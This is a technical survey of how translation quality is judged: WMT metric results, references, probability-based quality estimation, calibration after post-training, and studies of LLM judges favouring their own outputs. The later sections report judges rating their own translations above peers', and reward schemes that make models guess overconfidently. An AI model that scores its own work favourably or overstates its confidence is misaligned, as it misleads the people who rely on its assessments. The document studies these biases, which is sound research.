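Ties are a likelier explanation for Claude 4's segment-level score than a habit of picking the worse translation, since a model that did that most of the time would not score 0.833 at ranking systems. Prompted models tend to answer in round numbers such as 85 or 90, so they often give two translations the same score when a human rater prefers one. The segment-level measure counts each of these ties as an error. Its tie threshold can't correct this because it can turn close scores into ties but can't separate equal ones.

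A judge's average scores can rank two systems correctly even when its scores for individual passages often don't. Suppose system A's translation is better than system B's on every one of 200 passages. A judge scores the two equally on 70 percent of the passages, and on the rest it prefers A's translation 70 percent of the time, always by the same margin. If ties count as errors, its segment-level accuracy is only 21 percent, while random decimal scores, which almost never tie, would get 50 percent. But the judge prefers A about 42 times and B about 18 times, and the chance that A's average score is not higher than B's is less than one in a thousand.

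GEMBA-v2's results fit this explanation. It combines ten answers, which produces scores between the round numbers, and it beats GPT-4.1 on single passages despite using a smaller model. It does worse on systems, where ties matter less. However, the two judges may use different prompts, which could also affect the comparison.

Ties also can't explain why YiSi-1 and chrF beat trained judges that return decimals, such as MetricX-25-QE, when trained judges had usually won in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They suggest it may be due to the difficult source texts, the longer passages, the smaller number of passages per language pair, or the wider range of languages and translation quality. To check whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible for the string-based metrics' strong system-level results, they switched to a plain count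 of correctly ordered pairs of systems, but the scores barely changed.

Length is a plausible cause. Trained judges learned largely from ratings of single sentences, while a longer passage gives a measure like chrF more text to compare. But SEGALE-QE, an entry that extends MetricX by splitting passages into sentences and scoring each one, reached only 0.654 and 0.509, slightly below MetricX-25-QE on both levels. This suggests length is not the whole explanation, although the splitting may introduce errors. Some developers had also tuned their translation systems on COMET-type judges, which makes those judges less reliable on those systems. The organisers' selection of passages for human rating may also have favored chrF, because they used it to pick the passages where its scores differed most between systems.

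System-level agreement can also give false confidence about small leads. Lavie and colleagues calculated how large the gap between two systems' average scores must be for a significance test to have an 80 percent chance of finding a difference. They calculated one threshold for tests on the judge's own scores and another for tests on human ratings.

| Judge | Gap for the judge's own test | Gap for the human ratings |
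|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |

The judges use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a row. If GPT-4.1 puts one system 2 points ahead of another, the lead is probably statistically significant, but human ratings are likely to confirm a lead only when it is about four times the judge's own significance threshold. For COMETKiwi the factor is ten. Some of the gap between the thresholds comes from noise in the human ratings, which makes any difference harder to establish. The rest would come from errors that favor particular systems, which averaging doesn't remove.

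### What a reference adds

Two teams entered judges in versions with and without a reference. Comparing these versions is a better test of a reference's value than comparing YiSi-1 with GPT-4.1, which differ in almost every other way too. Both judges did better with references, but TASER gained more at segment level (0.050) than at system level (0.013), while MetricX-25 gained more at system level (0.046) than at segment level (0.015).

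The reference may not account for all of TASER's gain. TASER-Ref also scored translations from English into Italian and Maasai, which had no references, and it still beat TASER-No-Ref on those language pairs, by 0.028 on systems and 0.035 on single passages. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way, or at least vary from run to run, so a reference may improve TASER by less than 0.050 on single passages.

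COMET-22, which uses a reference, and COMETKiwi, which doesn't, are a less closely matched pair. Their developers trained them on the same ratings but started from different pretrained models. COMET-22 agrees better with human ratings, by 0.183 on systems and 0.055 on single passages. If most of that lead comes from the reference, an older and smaller judge gains far more from a reference than o3 does. This would make sense, because a judge that interprets the source less accurately benefits more from having the same meaning expressed in the target language.

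When ranking systems, the choice of judge matters more than whether it has a reference. GPT-4.1 without references ties for first place with TASER-Ref and scores 0.14 higher than COMET-22, which uses references. References still seem to help when scoring single passages (segment level), where the top five judges all use them.

On the two language pairs without references, GEMBA-v2 ranked systems best, at 0.764, and GPT-4.1 fell to 0.725. Both scores are lower than the results on the other 14 pairs, but two pairs with languages as different as Italian and Maasai are too few to show that the missing references caused the drop, especially since the judges that need no references had none on the other pairs either.

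### When the reference is poor

A reference helps only if it is good. WMT's raters also scored the reference translations, without treating them as correct. They ranked the reference alone in first place in five language pairs, but around the middle of about 20 entries in English into Russian, English into Chinese and Czech into German. A judge that rewards similarity to such a mid-ranked reference will penalize the best systems for improving on it.

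Lavie and colleagues compared each judge's system-level agreement in these two groups of language pairs. Where references were poor, agreement was 0.163 lower for YiSi-1 and about 0.15 lower for chrF and BLEU. It fell by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which uses the source as well as the reference. Several judges that use no reference had higher agreement where references were poor, and Command R7B had the largest gain, at 0.201.

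A poor reference can't have caused that gain, because Command R7B wasn't given the reference. Language is a more likely cause, since Russian, Chinese and German have far more training text than Icelandic and Estonian, both in the group with good references. The five judges that gained most were also the five smallest prompted models, which presumably struggle most with less common languages. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of the references with the difficulty of the languages. GPT-4.1 is a rough control because it uses no reference and should be less sensitive to the language. It lost 0.030, so the three pairs were probably not much harder to judge, and the references remain the best explanation for most of the 0.15 that the string-based metrics lost.

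Models can also produce usable references. For WMT's 2026 translation competition, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) had seven models translate each document, used trained QE judges to choose among the translations, and had GPT-5.5 edit a few of the winners. For 1,363 passages, they also had a translation written from scratch by a person. They scored 30 systems with chrF against each kind of reference and compared the rankings with the 2026 human ratings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones.

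Machine-made references can be as good as human ones for ranking systems, at least with chrF, the only metric in this test. But they are less independent of the systems being judged. GPT-5.5 produced 23 percent of the machine-made references and got the highest chrF score against them, while human raters placed it eighth.

### Judging without the source

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons, and the two SENTINEL probes measure how much agreement those reasons can produce. SENTINEL-SRC learned to predict the quality of a translation from the source alone. Hard passages tend to get worse translations, so its predictions would partly match human ratings in any test that compared translations of different passages. WMT prevents this by comparing only translations of the same passage, and the probe's segment-level score drops to about what it would get by calling every pair a tie.

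SENTINEL-CAND sees only the translation, yet its segment-level score of 0.494 is slightly above GPT-4.1's and only 0.005 below TASER-No-Ref's. GPT-4.1's ties may account for much of this. COMETKiwi is a fairer comparison because it is also a trained model that returns decimals. It sees the source and still scores lower than SENTINEL-CAND on both levels. SENTINEL-CAND's training included ratings up to 2022, while COMETKiwi's WMT ratings end in 2019, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, there is no sign that reading the source helped COMETKiwi on these texts.

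The probe can do this well because many faults are visible in the translation alone, such as bad grammar, a passage that breaks off, or text in the wrong script. Fluent translations also tend to be accurate, so a judge can often predict accuracy without checking it. An agreement score can't show whether a judge takes this shortcut, because a judge that compares the translation with the source and a judge that ignores the source can both reach 0.49 on single passages.

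The results for systems are more encouraging. SENTINEL-CAND reaches only 0.572, while GPT-4.1 reaches 0.849. A judge that assessed fluency alone would be unlikely to lead by that much, so GPT-4.1 very probably uses the source, even if its scores for single passages are too coarse to show it.

### What agreement on a fixed set of outputs leaves out

All these figures describe particular collections of translations, and a judge's agreement with people can vary a great deal between collections. One reason is that the spread of quality differs. If a judge's errors have the same variance as quality across a whole test set, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If only the good translations are kept, and the variance in quality among them is a tenth as large, the correlation falls to 0.30 even though the judge makes the same errors.

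Kanojia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three trained QE judges on the 2025 human ratings for seven language pairs. Across all 25,824 rated translations, the judges' segment-level correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.55, depending on the judge and the language pair. When the team kept only the translation of each passage that people had rated highest, the correlation was 0.071 for CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of COMETKiwi, and 0.166 for xCOMET-XL, a related judge that also marks errors. But it was 0.495 for MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25.

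That last figure probably overstates how closely MetricX-24 matches human ratings, because the calculation pools the seven language pairs. The best translations into Estonian and Icelandic got lower human ratings than the best translations in the other pairs, and MetricX-24 also gave them its worst scores. This raises the correlation even if MetricX-24 can't tell good translations apart within a language. When Kanojia and colleagues compared translations in pairs, each of the three judges picked the one people preferred only 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

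The same three judges agreed closely with each other on the candidates for the 2026 references, with scores that correlated at 0.79 to 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues attribute this to the judges' ability to separate usable translations from broken ones, rather than to skill at ranking the usable ones. The judges would therefore be much less helpful for choosing the best of the usable translations than those correlations suggest.

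Asking a judge to mark specific errors doesn't avoid the problem. xCOMET-XL marked 6.77 errors per paragraph in the 2025 translations, while human annotators marked 0.72. Its error counts had a correlation of only −0.14 with the human quality scores, compared with −0.69 for the human error counts. The stronger human correlation is partly expected because in ESA the same person marks the errors and gives the score.

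A collection may also contain few examples of some kinds of text. WMT's sets are mostly machine output, so a judge could misjudge human translations with little effect on its agreement score. FACET's 2026 rankings give some reason to worry about this. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3 in a field of about 30. Kim and colleagues suggest that FACET may be rewarding the extra polish of a corrected text, or that it may prefer translations that stay close to the source's structure and penalize a human translator's freer choices. They had no human ratings to decide between these explanations. In Icelandic and Estonian, FACET ranked the from-scratch translations eighth and ninth, whereas in 2025 human raters had put the references for both languages alone in first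 place. This somewhat favors the second explanation, but the texts were different and the machine systems had another year to improve.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of matched quality in several languages and found that metrics scored them differently depending on the language. WMT's results can hide this bias because WMT computes agreement separately for each language pair and then averages the results. A judge could score every translation into Thai too high without lowering its measured agreement. A company that used one cut-off score for all its languages would then accept more bad translations into Thai.

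Finally, the translations in these tests existed before the judge scored them. A developer who uses the judge to choose among many candidates will end up with more of whatever the judge overrates. When Kanojia and colleagues had their quality-estimation judges pick the best candidate for each document, some of the translations chosen for Kazakh were in fluent Russian.

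## A model's own probabilities as a measure of quality

Any model can grade its own translations by their probabilities with almost no extra computation, but the grades are accurate only if good translations get higher probabilities than bad ones. UvA-MT, which graded this way in 2025, ranked translation systems less accurately than a probe that never saw the translations, partly because of what the probabilities measure.

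### How a common mistake outscores a correct translation

The fragments that a language model writes, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. At each step, the probabilities of all the tokens in its vocabulary add up to 1. The usual score for a translation of T tokens is its average log-probability:

score = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | source, earlier tokens)

Dividing by T keeps long translations from scoring low just because they are long. A score of 0 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1, and less probable tokens make the score more negative.

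Take the Italian sentence "Mario è educato", which means "Mario is polite." "Educato" looks like "educated", so a model with weak Italian might favor the wrong word. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "Mario" a probability of 0.98 and "is" 0.90. With invented probabilities for the last word, the scores are:

| Translation | Probability of last word | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
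| Mario is educated (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| Mario is polite | 0.30 | −0.44 |
| Mario is courteous | 0.02 | −1.35 |

The mistake scores highest because the misreading that produces it also makes it probable. "Courteous" is a good translation but scores far below the mistake because translators seldom choose it.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step. It is −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, and it is 0 when one token has all the probability. High entropy suggests that the model is uncertain, but entropy doesn't depend on which token the model then picks. All three translations begin with "Mario is", so they have the same entropy at every step. Entropy also can't distinguish harmless uncertainty from harmful uncertainty. An even split between "polite" and "courteous" has the same entropy as an even split between "polite" and "educated".

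A third approach is to check whether repeated runs disagree. The user can sample several translations, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. If the model has only half learned the word "educato", some runs will probably produce "polite" and others "educated". If it has firmly learned the wrong meaning, every run will repeat the mistake.

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, tested one speech model, Whisper, on two tasks to show how much the choice of wording matters. Whisper usually put nearly all its probability on one token when transcribing speech, where only one answer is right, but often split it among several when translating speech. They therefore proposed adding up the probabilities of the leading tokens and giving the total to whichever of them the model chose. In the example, this would raise "polite" from 0.30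 to 0.80 and leave "courteous" at 0.02, but it would also raise "educated" to 0.80, so the correction removes the penalty for having close alternatives without showing which of them is right.

*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) adds an output layer that scores each token independently, so that several good words can all score high. For English–German translations by Tower, an open translation model, the new layer's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with quality, compared with 0.15 for raw probability. The 0.15 probably understates how well probabilities can measure quality in general, because the raw score multiplies token probabilities without correcting for length. COMETKiwi reached 0.56, but the quality scores in this test came from xCOMET, a related judge, which may have favored it. On biomedical translations with human ratings, the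 new layer generally beat COMETKiwi. To avoid teaching the layer that valid alternatives are wrong, its training never uses the original model's leading tokens as examples of errors. This is a likely weakness, because mistakes that the model strongly favors would also be left out.

A model can even assign very high probability to a poor output. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) describes the "beam search curse", in which translations get worse as a system searches more thoroughly for its most probable output. Above a certain likelihood, a translation's likelihood is only weakly related to its quality. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, with the model's own probability as the measure.

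### Unsupervised quality estimation in 2020

The idea nevertheless had a promising start. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested it on Wikipedia sentences in six translation directions, with one translation system for each. Professional translators scored the output from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran each system 30 times with dropout. One measure averaged the log-probability over these runs, and another compared the wording of the resulting translations.

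The table gives correlations with the human scores. The trained judge had learned from 7,000 rated translations in each direction.

| Direction | Log-probability | Log-probability with dropout | Similarity of dropout translations | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Estonian–English | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Nepali–English | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
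| Sinhala–English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| English–Chinese | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| English–German | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The dropout measures, which use no ratings, roughly matched the trained judge in four of the six translation directions. Correlations for English–German were low for every method, mainly because most translations were good. Half scored above 88, which left little variation to predict.

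An Estonian example shows why disagreement between runs helps identify poor translations. The system translated a sentence about people fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout, "candle" changed to "penny" in one run and "carpenter" in another. A good translation in the same set changed only slightly, for example from "split" to "gap".

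Average log-probability can rank a very bad translation above a much better one. Fomicheva and colleagues compare two Estonian–English translations that people scored 62 and 1. Their average log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, respectively. The worse translation's function words, such as articles and prepositions, were probable enough to offset its improbable content words.

Plain probability also barely changed on unfamiliar text. The Estonian system's average score was −0.440 on text like its training data and −0.445 on the 500 Wikipedia sentences least like that data. With dropout, the score fell more, from −0.592 to −0.685.

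These results are encouraging for deciding which sentences need a human check. They are much weaker evidence about choosing between translations of the same sentence. The test had only one translation of each sentence, so a measure could do well just by tracking how hard each sentence was to translate.

### When the answer depends on the annotator

A user may also want to know which words in a translation are wrong. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 measures for finding them across 12 translation directions. Ten used only the translating model's internal signals, and the other four were versions of xCOMET.

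They reported average precision. This metric ranks the words from most to least suspicious, calculates the share of errors among the words up to and including each real error, and averages those shares. A random ranking scores about the overall share of words that are errors.

In the six directions with Wikipedia text, a random order scored 0.34 and negative log-probability scored 0.43. The best internal measure, the variance of log-probability under dropout, scored 0.47, and the best version of xCOMET scored 0.56. In WMT translations by Aya23, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, only about 5 percent of the words were errors. On these translations, entropy scored 0.10, log-probability 0.08 and xCOMET 0.16. Measures that used attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, scored close to random throughout.

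These figures depend on whose corrections count as errors. In one dataset, six professional translators edited the same output. One English sentence asked why people "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps", and the Italian translation had them making "an extra jump". One editor replaced this with the Italian idiom for doing somersaults, and another changed it to additional, superfluous steps. A third rewrote the opening, changing "people" to "iPhone users". Each edit marks different words as wrong, and the third hardly corrects an error.

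For English–Dutch, the dropout measure's average precision was 0.13 against one editor and 0.45 against another, with the same translations and scores. Most of the difference arises because the first editor changed 7 percent of the words and the second changed 34 percent. The 0.13 is arguably the better result, because it is about 1.9 times what chance would give, while the 0.45 is only 1.3 times.

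With a single editor's labels, the confidence intervals of the best measures overlapped so much that another editor's labels could have changed their ranking. Sarti and colleagues then counted how many editors had changed each word. All the measures they report agreed better with these counts as they added editors, and the dropout measure improved most. That measure seems to respond to words that many people would change, a pattern that one editor's choices can hide. Sarti and colleagues recommend using several annotators. Because annotators can disagree, the same caution applies to any claim that a model's confidence matches human judgment.

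### UvA-MT's calibrated probabilities

If raw probabilities follow quality only loosely, training might bring them closer. UvA-MT took this approach, using a method that Wu and colleagues call calibration. Here the term means that, among translations of the same sentence, the better ones should have higher likelihoods. This is looser than the usual meaning, which is that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

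The method needs several translations of each source sentence and a quality score for each from an outside judge. Let z be the log-probability that the model gives a translation, and q the outside judge's score. Training minimizes

loss = −correlation(z, q) + fine-tuning loss

where the correlation is across the translations of one sentence. If an outside judge scored "polite" and "courteous" high and "educated" low, training would shift probability from the third toward the first two. The fine-tuning term is ordinary training on the highest-scoring translation. It is there because a correlation depends only on relative values, so a model could reach a high correlation while giving every good translation a tiny probability.

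In *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, Wu and Monz (2025) applied this to Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations of each source passage in the WMT25 test set, and CometKiwi-XXL, a much larger relative of COMETKiwi, scored them. After training Gemma, they used its average log-probability for a translation as that translation's grade.

UvA-MT's builders used no human ratings directly, but CometKiwi models are trained on them. UvA-MT's probabilities therefore reflect human judgments indirectly, along with any errors CometKiwi-XXL makes.

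The offline results looked strong. Wu and colleagues tested the method on Tower, using English–German and English–Russian sentences with MQM ratings. Increasing Tower from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved its translations but hardly changed how well its probabilities tracked quality. Calibration improved both the translations and the tracking. For English–German, the calibrated 13-billion-parameter model agreed with the human ratings better than COMETKiwi did, which is not very surprising because it was calibrated using a larger and newer version of COMETKiwi. In a comparison of 200 English–Chinese outputs from a related Tower model, people preferred the calibrated version 106 times and the uncalibrated version 32 times.

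In the 2025 competition, however, UvA-MT scored below COMETKiwi both for ranking systems (0.466) and on single passages (0.464). Since the offline tests, Gemma had replaced Tower, paragraphs had replaced sentences, and there were now 16 language pairs. The offline test also compared translations of different sentences with each other, which WMT's segment-level measure doesn't do.

Another problem, which Wu and Monz point out, is that their model gives its own translations significantly higher scores. This follows almost directly from the method. A model translates by searching for an output to which it assigns a high probability, so that output will also score well when probability is the measure of quality. The offline tests didn't reveal this because they included none of the model's own translations. Prompted judges can also be biased toward their own outputs, but their bias doesn't follow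 from the definition of the score.

However, self-preference can't explain most of the poor result. With about 20 systems in a language pair, there are 190 pairs of systems, and UvA-MT's own translations appear in at most 19 of them. Even if UvA-MT got no credit for judging those 19, its average on the other 171 would be 0.52, hardly better than the 0.51 of a probe without access to the translations.

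Another test by Lavie and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They recalculated the system rankings using only systems whose developers were unlikely to have tuned them on a judge's scores, mostly general-purpose models and public translation services. This should have excluded UvA-MT's translations, since CometKiwi-XXL's scores had shaped them. COMETKiwi's agreement with people rose from 0.526 to 0.551, but UvA-MT's fell to 0.374, which is far enough below 0.5 to mean that it tended to rank the better system lower.

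The reason may be the "courteous" problem on the scale of whole systems. The strongest translators in the test were probably larger models that translate more freely than Gemma 3 12B would. If Gemma gives their wording a low probability, it will consistently score them too low, and averaging over passages won't remove the error. This explanation would also account for why UvA-MT did somewhat better than random scores on single passages but failed to rank systems, though Wu and Monz's paper doesn't test it.

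UvA-MT was more useful for finding very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each judge identified translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best cut-off for each judge. They reported F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are bad with the share of bad translations that are flagged. For English into Serbian, UvA-MT scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for COMETKiwi and 0.86 for a second human annotator. Some systems had written Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic, and a model prompted for Cyrillic would give that output a very low probability. For English into Russian, UvA-MT scored only 0.10, slightly below the probe that is given only the source.

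### Stated confidence and the effect of post-training

A user can also ask the model how sure it is instead of reading off its probabilities. This might avoid the wording problem, since a model could in principle rate both "polite" and "courteous" as certainly right. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tried five ways of asking in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*. They asked Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each assess its own translations from English into five languages, without revealing that the translations were its own.

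Stated and computed confidence were about equally poor at finding wrong tokens. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for random guesses. The two kinds of confidence were also nearly unrelated, with average correlations between −0.07 and 0.17. Combining them might catch more errors than either does alone, but the correlations could also be low because both signals are mostly noise.

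Marashian and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, which groups tokens by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that are correct in each group, and averages the gaps. Entropy had the lowest error, at 0.05 to 0.06, while asking for a confidence score for each word gave about 0.25. But a measure with low calibration error isn't necessarily useful for finding mistakes. Only about one token in twenty was wrong, so a measure that gave every token 95 percent confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish wrong tokens from correct ones.

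When Llama's confidence in its translations was miscalibrated, it was generally too low. Outside translation, the usual complaint about chat models is overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, worsens calibration even when it improves accuracy. Assistants are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

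*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites one explanation from earlier work, "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences shifts probability toward the favored kind of answer and away from others that could be right. Rewards can also cause overconfidence. If a wrong answer gets at least as much reward as "I don't know", a model does best by always guessing, and the reward doesn't train it to lower its confidence when it guesses.

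How well a model's confidence indicates quality depends on the type of training and on the position in the answer. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tracked confidence through models' written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. After distillation, in which a model produces outputs and learns from another model's guidance on them, confidence was useful early in the reasoning, but later on, higher confidence could go with worse answers.

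Further training can restore some of the lost calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on their own correct answers after reinforcement learning and reached a calibration error of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had models state a confidence with each answer and rewarded them for calibration as well as accuracy, which improved calibration without much loss of accuracy. Both methods require knowing which answers are correct. Most translations have no answer key, so UvA-MT had to get its training signal from another judge.

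## Whether judges favour their own outputs

UvA-MT overrates its own translations because its quality score is the probability it assigns to them. A prompted judge's scoring method doesn't build in this bias, so researchers have to test whether the judge favours its own outputs. This is hard because a model that gives itself the top score may be the best one.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the raw scores can be. Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, answered 500 instructions and then picked the better answer to each. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0 percent of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time. By that standard Qwen underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's judgments alone would suggest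 a slight bias in their favour.

### Three ways to separate quality from favoritism

To measure self-preference, researchers need an estimate of how good the judge's outputs really are. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, get theirs from the other models in the test. Each judge ranks the models on every passage, with 1 as the best rank, and

self-bias = average rank a model gives itself − average rank its peers give it

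Self-bias can be measured as the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank its peers give it. A model that ranks itself 1.2 when its peers rank it 1.5 has a self-bias of −0.3, and a negative value means that it favours itself. This method needs no human ratings, which is useful for languages with few qualified raters, but it assumes that the peers are right on average.

Peers that favor themselves break this assumption. Suppose three models are equally good and judges never give ties. A fair judge would give each model an average rank of 2. If one model judges fairly but each of the other two always ranks itself first, those two will rank the fair model second or third, for an average of 2.5, and the formula will give it a self-bias of −0.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure self-preference relative to the peers, not the truth.

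Chen and colleagues use their panel as the standard instead. It consists of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and they call its verdicts gold judgments. Their DBG score is

share of comparisons the judge awards to itself − share the panel awards to it

For Qwen2.5-72B this is −2.2 percentage points. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the stronger model 66 wins and people gave it 63, but the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

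The DBG score assumes that the panel has no bias for or against the judge, and that the judge's only systematic error is to favor itself. Weak judges violate the second assumption. A judge that picks at random awards itself half the comparisons, so if its answers deserve to win 8 percent of the time, its DBG score is 42 points without any favoritism. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points when compared with Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but much of the improvement with size could come from larger models being better at judging.

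Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoid this problem with a regression on human ratings. Leaving out random error and some constants, they model each score as

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from the judge's model family)

β measures how closely the judge's scores follow people's scores, and γ is the bonus the judge gives its own outputs. A judge that scores at random would have β and γ near zero. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people score two outputs at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

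The regression assumes that the human scores capture quality and that people and judges share any other tastes. If a judge writes long answers and likes them more than people do, γ will include that taste. Noise in the human scores lowers the estimate of β, which shifts some of the judge's real lead into γ. If β is really 0.8 and half the variance in the human scores is noise, a judge whose outputs are truly 0.05 better would appear to give itself a bonus of 0.02.

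Spiliopoulou and colleagues found effects of about that size. They had nine models answer 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarization tasks, and three trained raters scored every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against itself. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, so replacing a judge with a larger model from the same family may not remove the bias. The results were similar when scores from a model family excluded from the comparison replaced the human scores, so noise in the human ratings probably isn't the whole explanation. The effects are small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, where a bonus of 0.02 can reverse the order of two good models.

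### Three models translate and grade each other

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiment on translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best systems at WMT in 2025. They chose languages with low to medium amounts of training text because the models' translations differed enough there to compare. The models translated from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara.

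In the full version of the test, each model wrote 200 source texts per direction, with instructions to vary the topic, style and length. All three models translated the texts. The model that had written them then scored each translation from 1 to 6 without using a reference. These are the average ranks for the four directions into English:

| Translator | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Ranked by Claude |
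|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Most averages are well below 2, presumably because translations with the same score share the better rank. Each model ranked itself first, but the judges' rankings of the other two models fit a single order, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third. GPT-4.1 put Gemini ahead of Claude, Claude put Gemini ahead of GPT-4.1, and Gemini put GPT-4.1 ahead of Claude. Claude came last in that order but gave itself the largest lead, with a self-bias of 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

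Some of these leads could be real, because each model judged translations of texts it had written, and it might translate its own texts unusually well. Xu and colleagues therefore had MetricX-QE, a separately trained judge, score translations of the model-written texts. They also had the models themselves judge translations of human-written sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set.

| Who wrote the texts | Who scored | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
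|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| The model | MetricX-QE | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| People | The model | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

The second row suggests that models have an advantage on their own texts. This makes scores on those texts a misleading measure of how well a model translates ordinary Bemba, even though the advantage isn't favouritism by a judge.

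Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the texts and judging the translations compound each other, because every model's self-bias was larger when it did both than when it only wrote the texts. The results on human-written texts cast some doubt on this. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favored themselves more on those texts than on texts they had written, and only Claude favored itself less. Xu and colleagues point out that the texts differ, so these results aren't strictly comparable. Judging alone is clearly enough to produce self-bias, but it is less clear that a model becomes a more biased judge when it also wrote the texts.

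### The role of repetitive source texts

Xu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage on self-written texts to repetition. In Bemba and Aymara, each model reused a small set of its own phrases despite the instructions to vary. To measure this, they used chrF to compare each text with all the others, including those on different topics, and averaged its five highest similarity scores. In Bemba, the averages were 36 to 39 for texts by the same model and 32 to 36 for texts by different models.

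Gemini got stuck repeating the same words in 22.3 percent of its texts and GPT-4.1 in 5.8 percent, but this happened in none of Claude's texts. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about cell phones repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini still translated it into a normal passage that ended with a mention of "various other activities."

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model repairs its own broken texts better than other models do, which would raise its score. Their evidence is weak. In translating Gemini's 89 broken texts, Gemini kept the repetition in 77, GPT-4.1 in 81 and Claude in 84.

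They have better evidence that repetitive texts increase self-bias in general. From each model's 200 texts, they selected the 50 that were most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 that were least similar. The table shows self-bias on both sets, averaged over Bemba and Aymara:

| Model | Scored by MetricX-QE: repetitive | Varied | Scored by the model: repetitive | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
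| Gemini | −0.240 | −0.170 | −0.400 | −0.250 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.296 | −0.195 | −0.280 | −0.265 |
| Claude | −0.205 | 0.045 | −0.685 | −0.600 |

Varied texts reduced the bias for every model when MetricX-QE scored the translations. When the models did the scoring, GPT-4.1's bias barely changed and Claude's remained very large. A developer who uses a model to generate a test set can reduce that model's advantage by filtering out repetitive texts, but will still need a different judge.

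The experiment provides little evidence about languages with plenty of training text. On Chinese–English, Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and those of both rivals 5.998. Each judge again scored itself highest, but nearly every translation was at the top of the scale, so the scores could not have revealed a strong preference. Xu and colleagues also tested the models on open-ended chatbot questions, where Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba. They read this as a sign that the bias grows as a model's command of the language weakens. GPT-4.1 is an exception, with a self-bias of about −0.21 in both languages.

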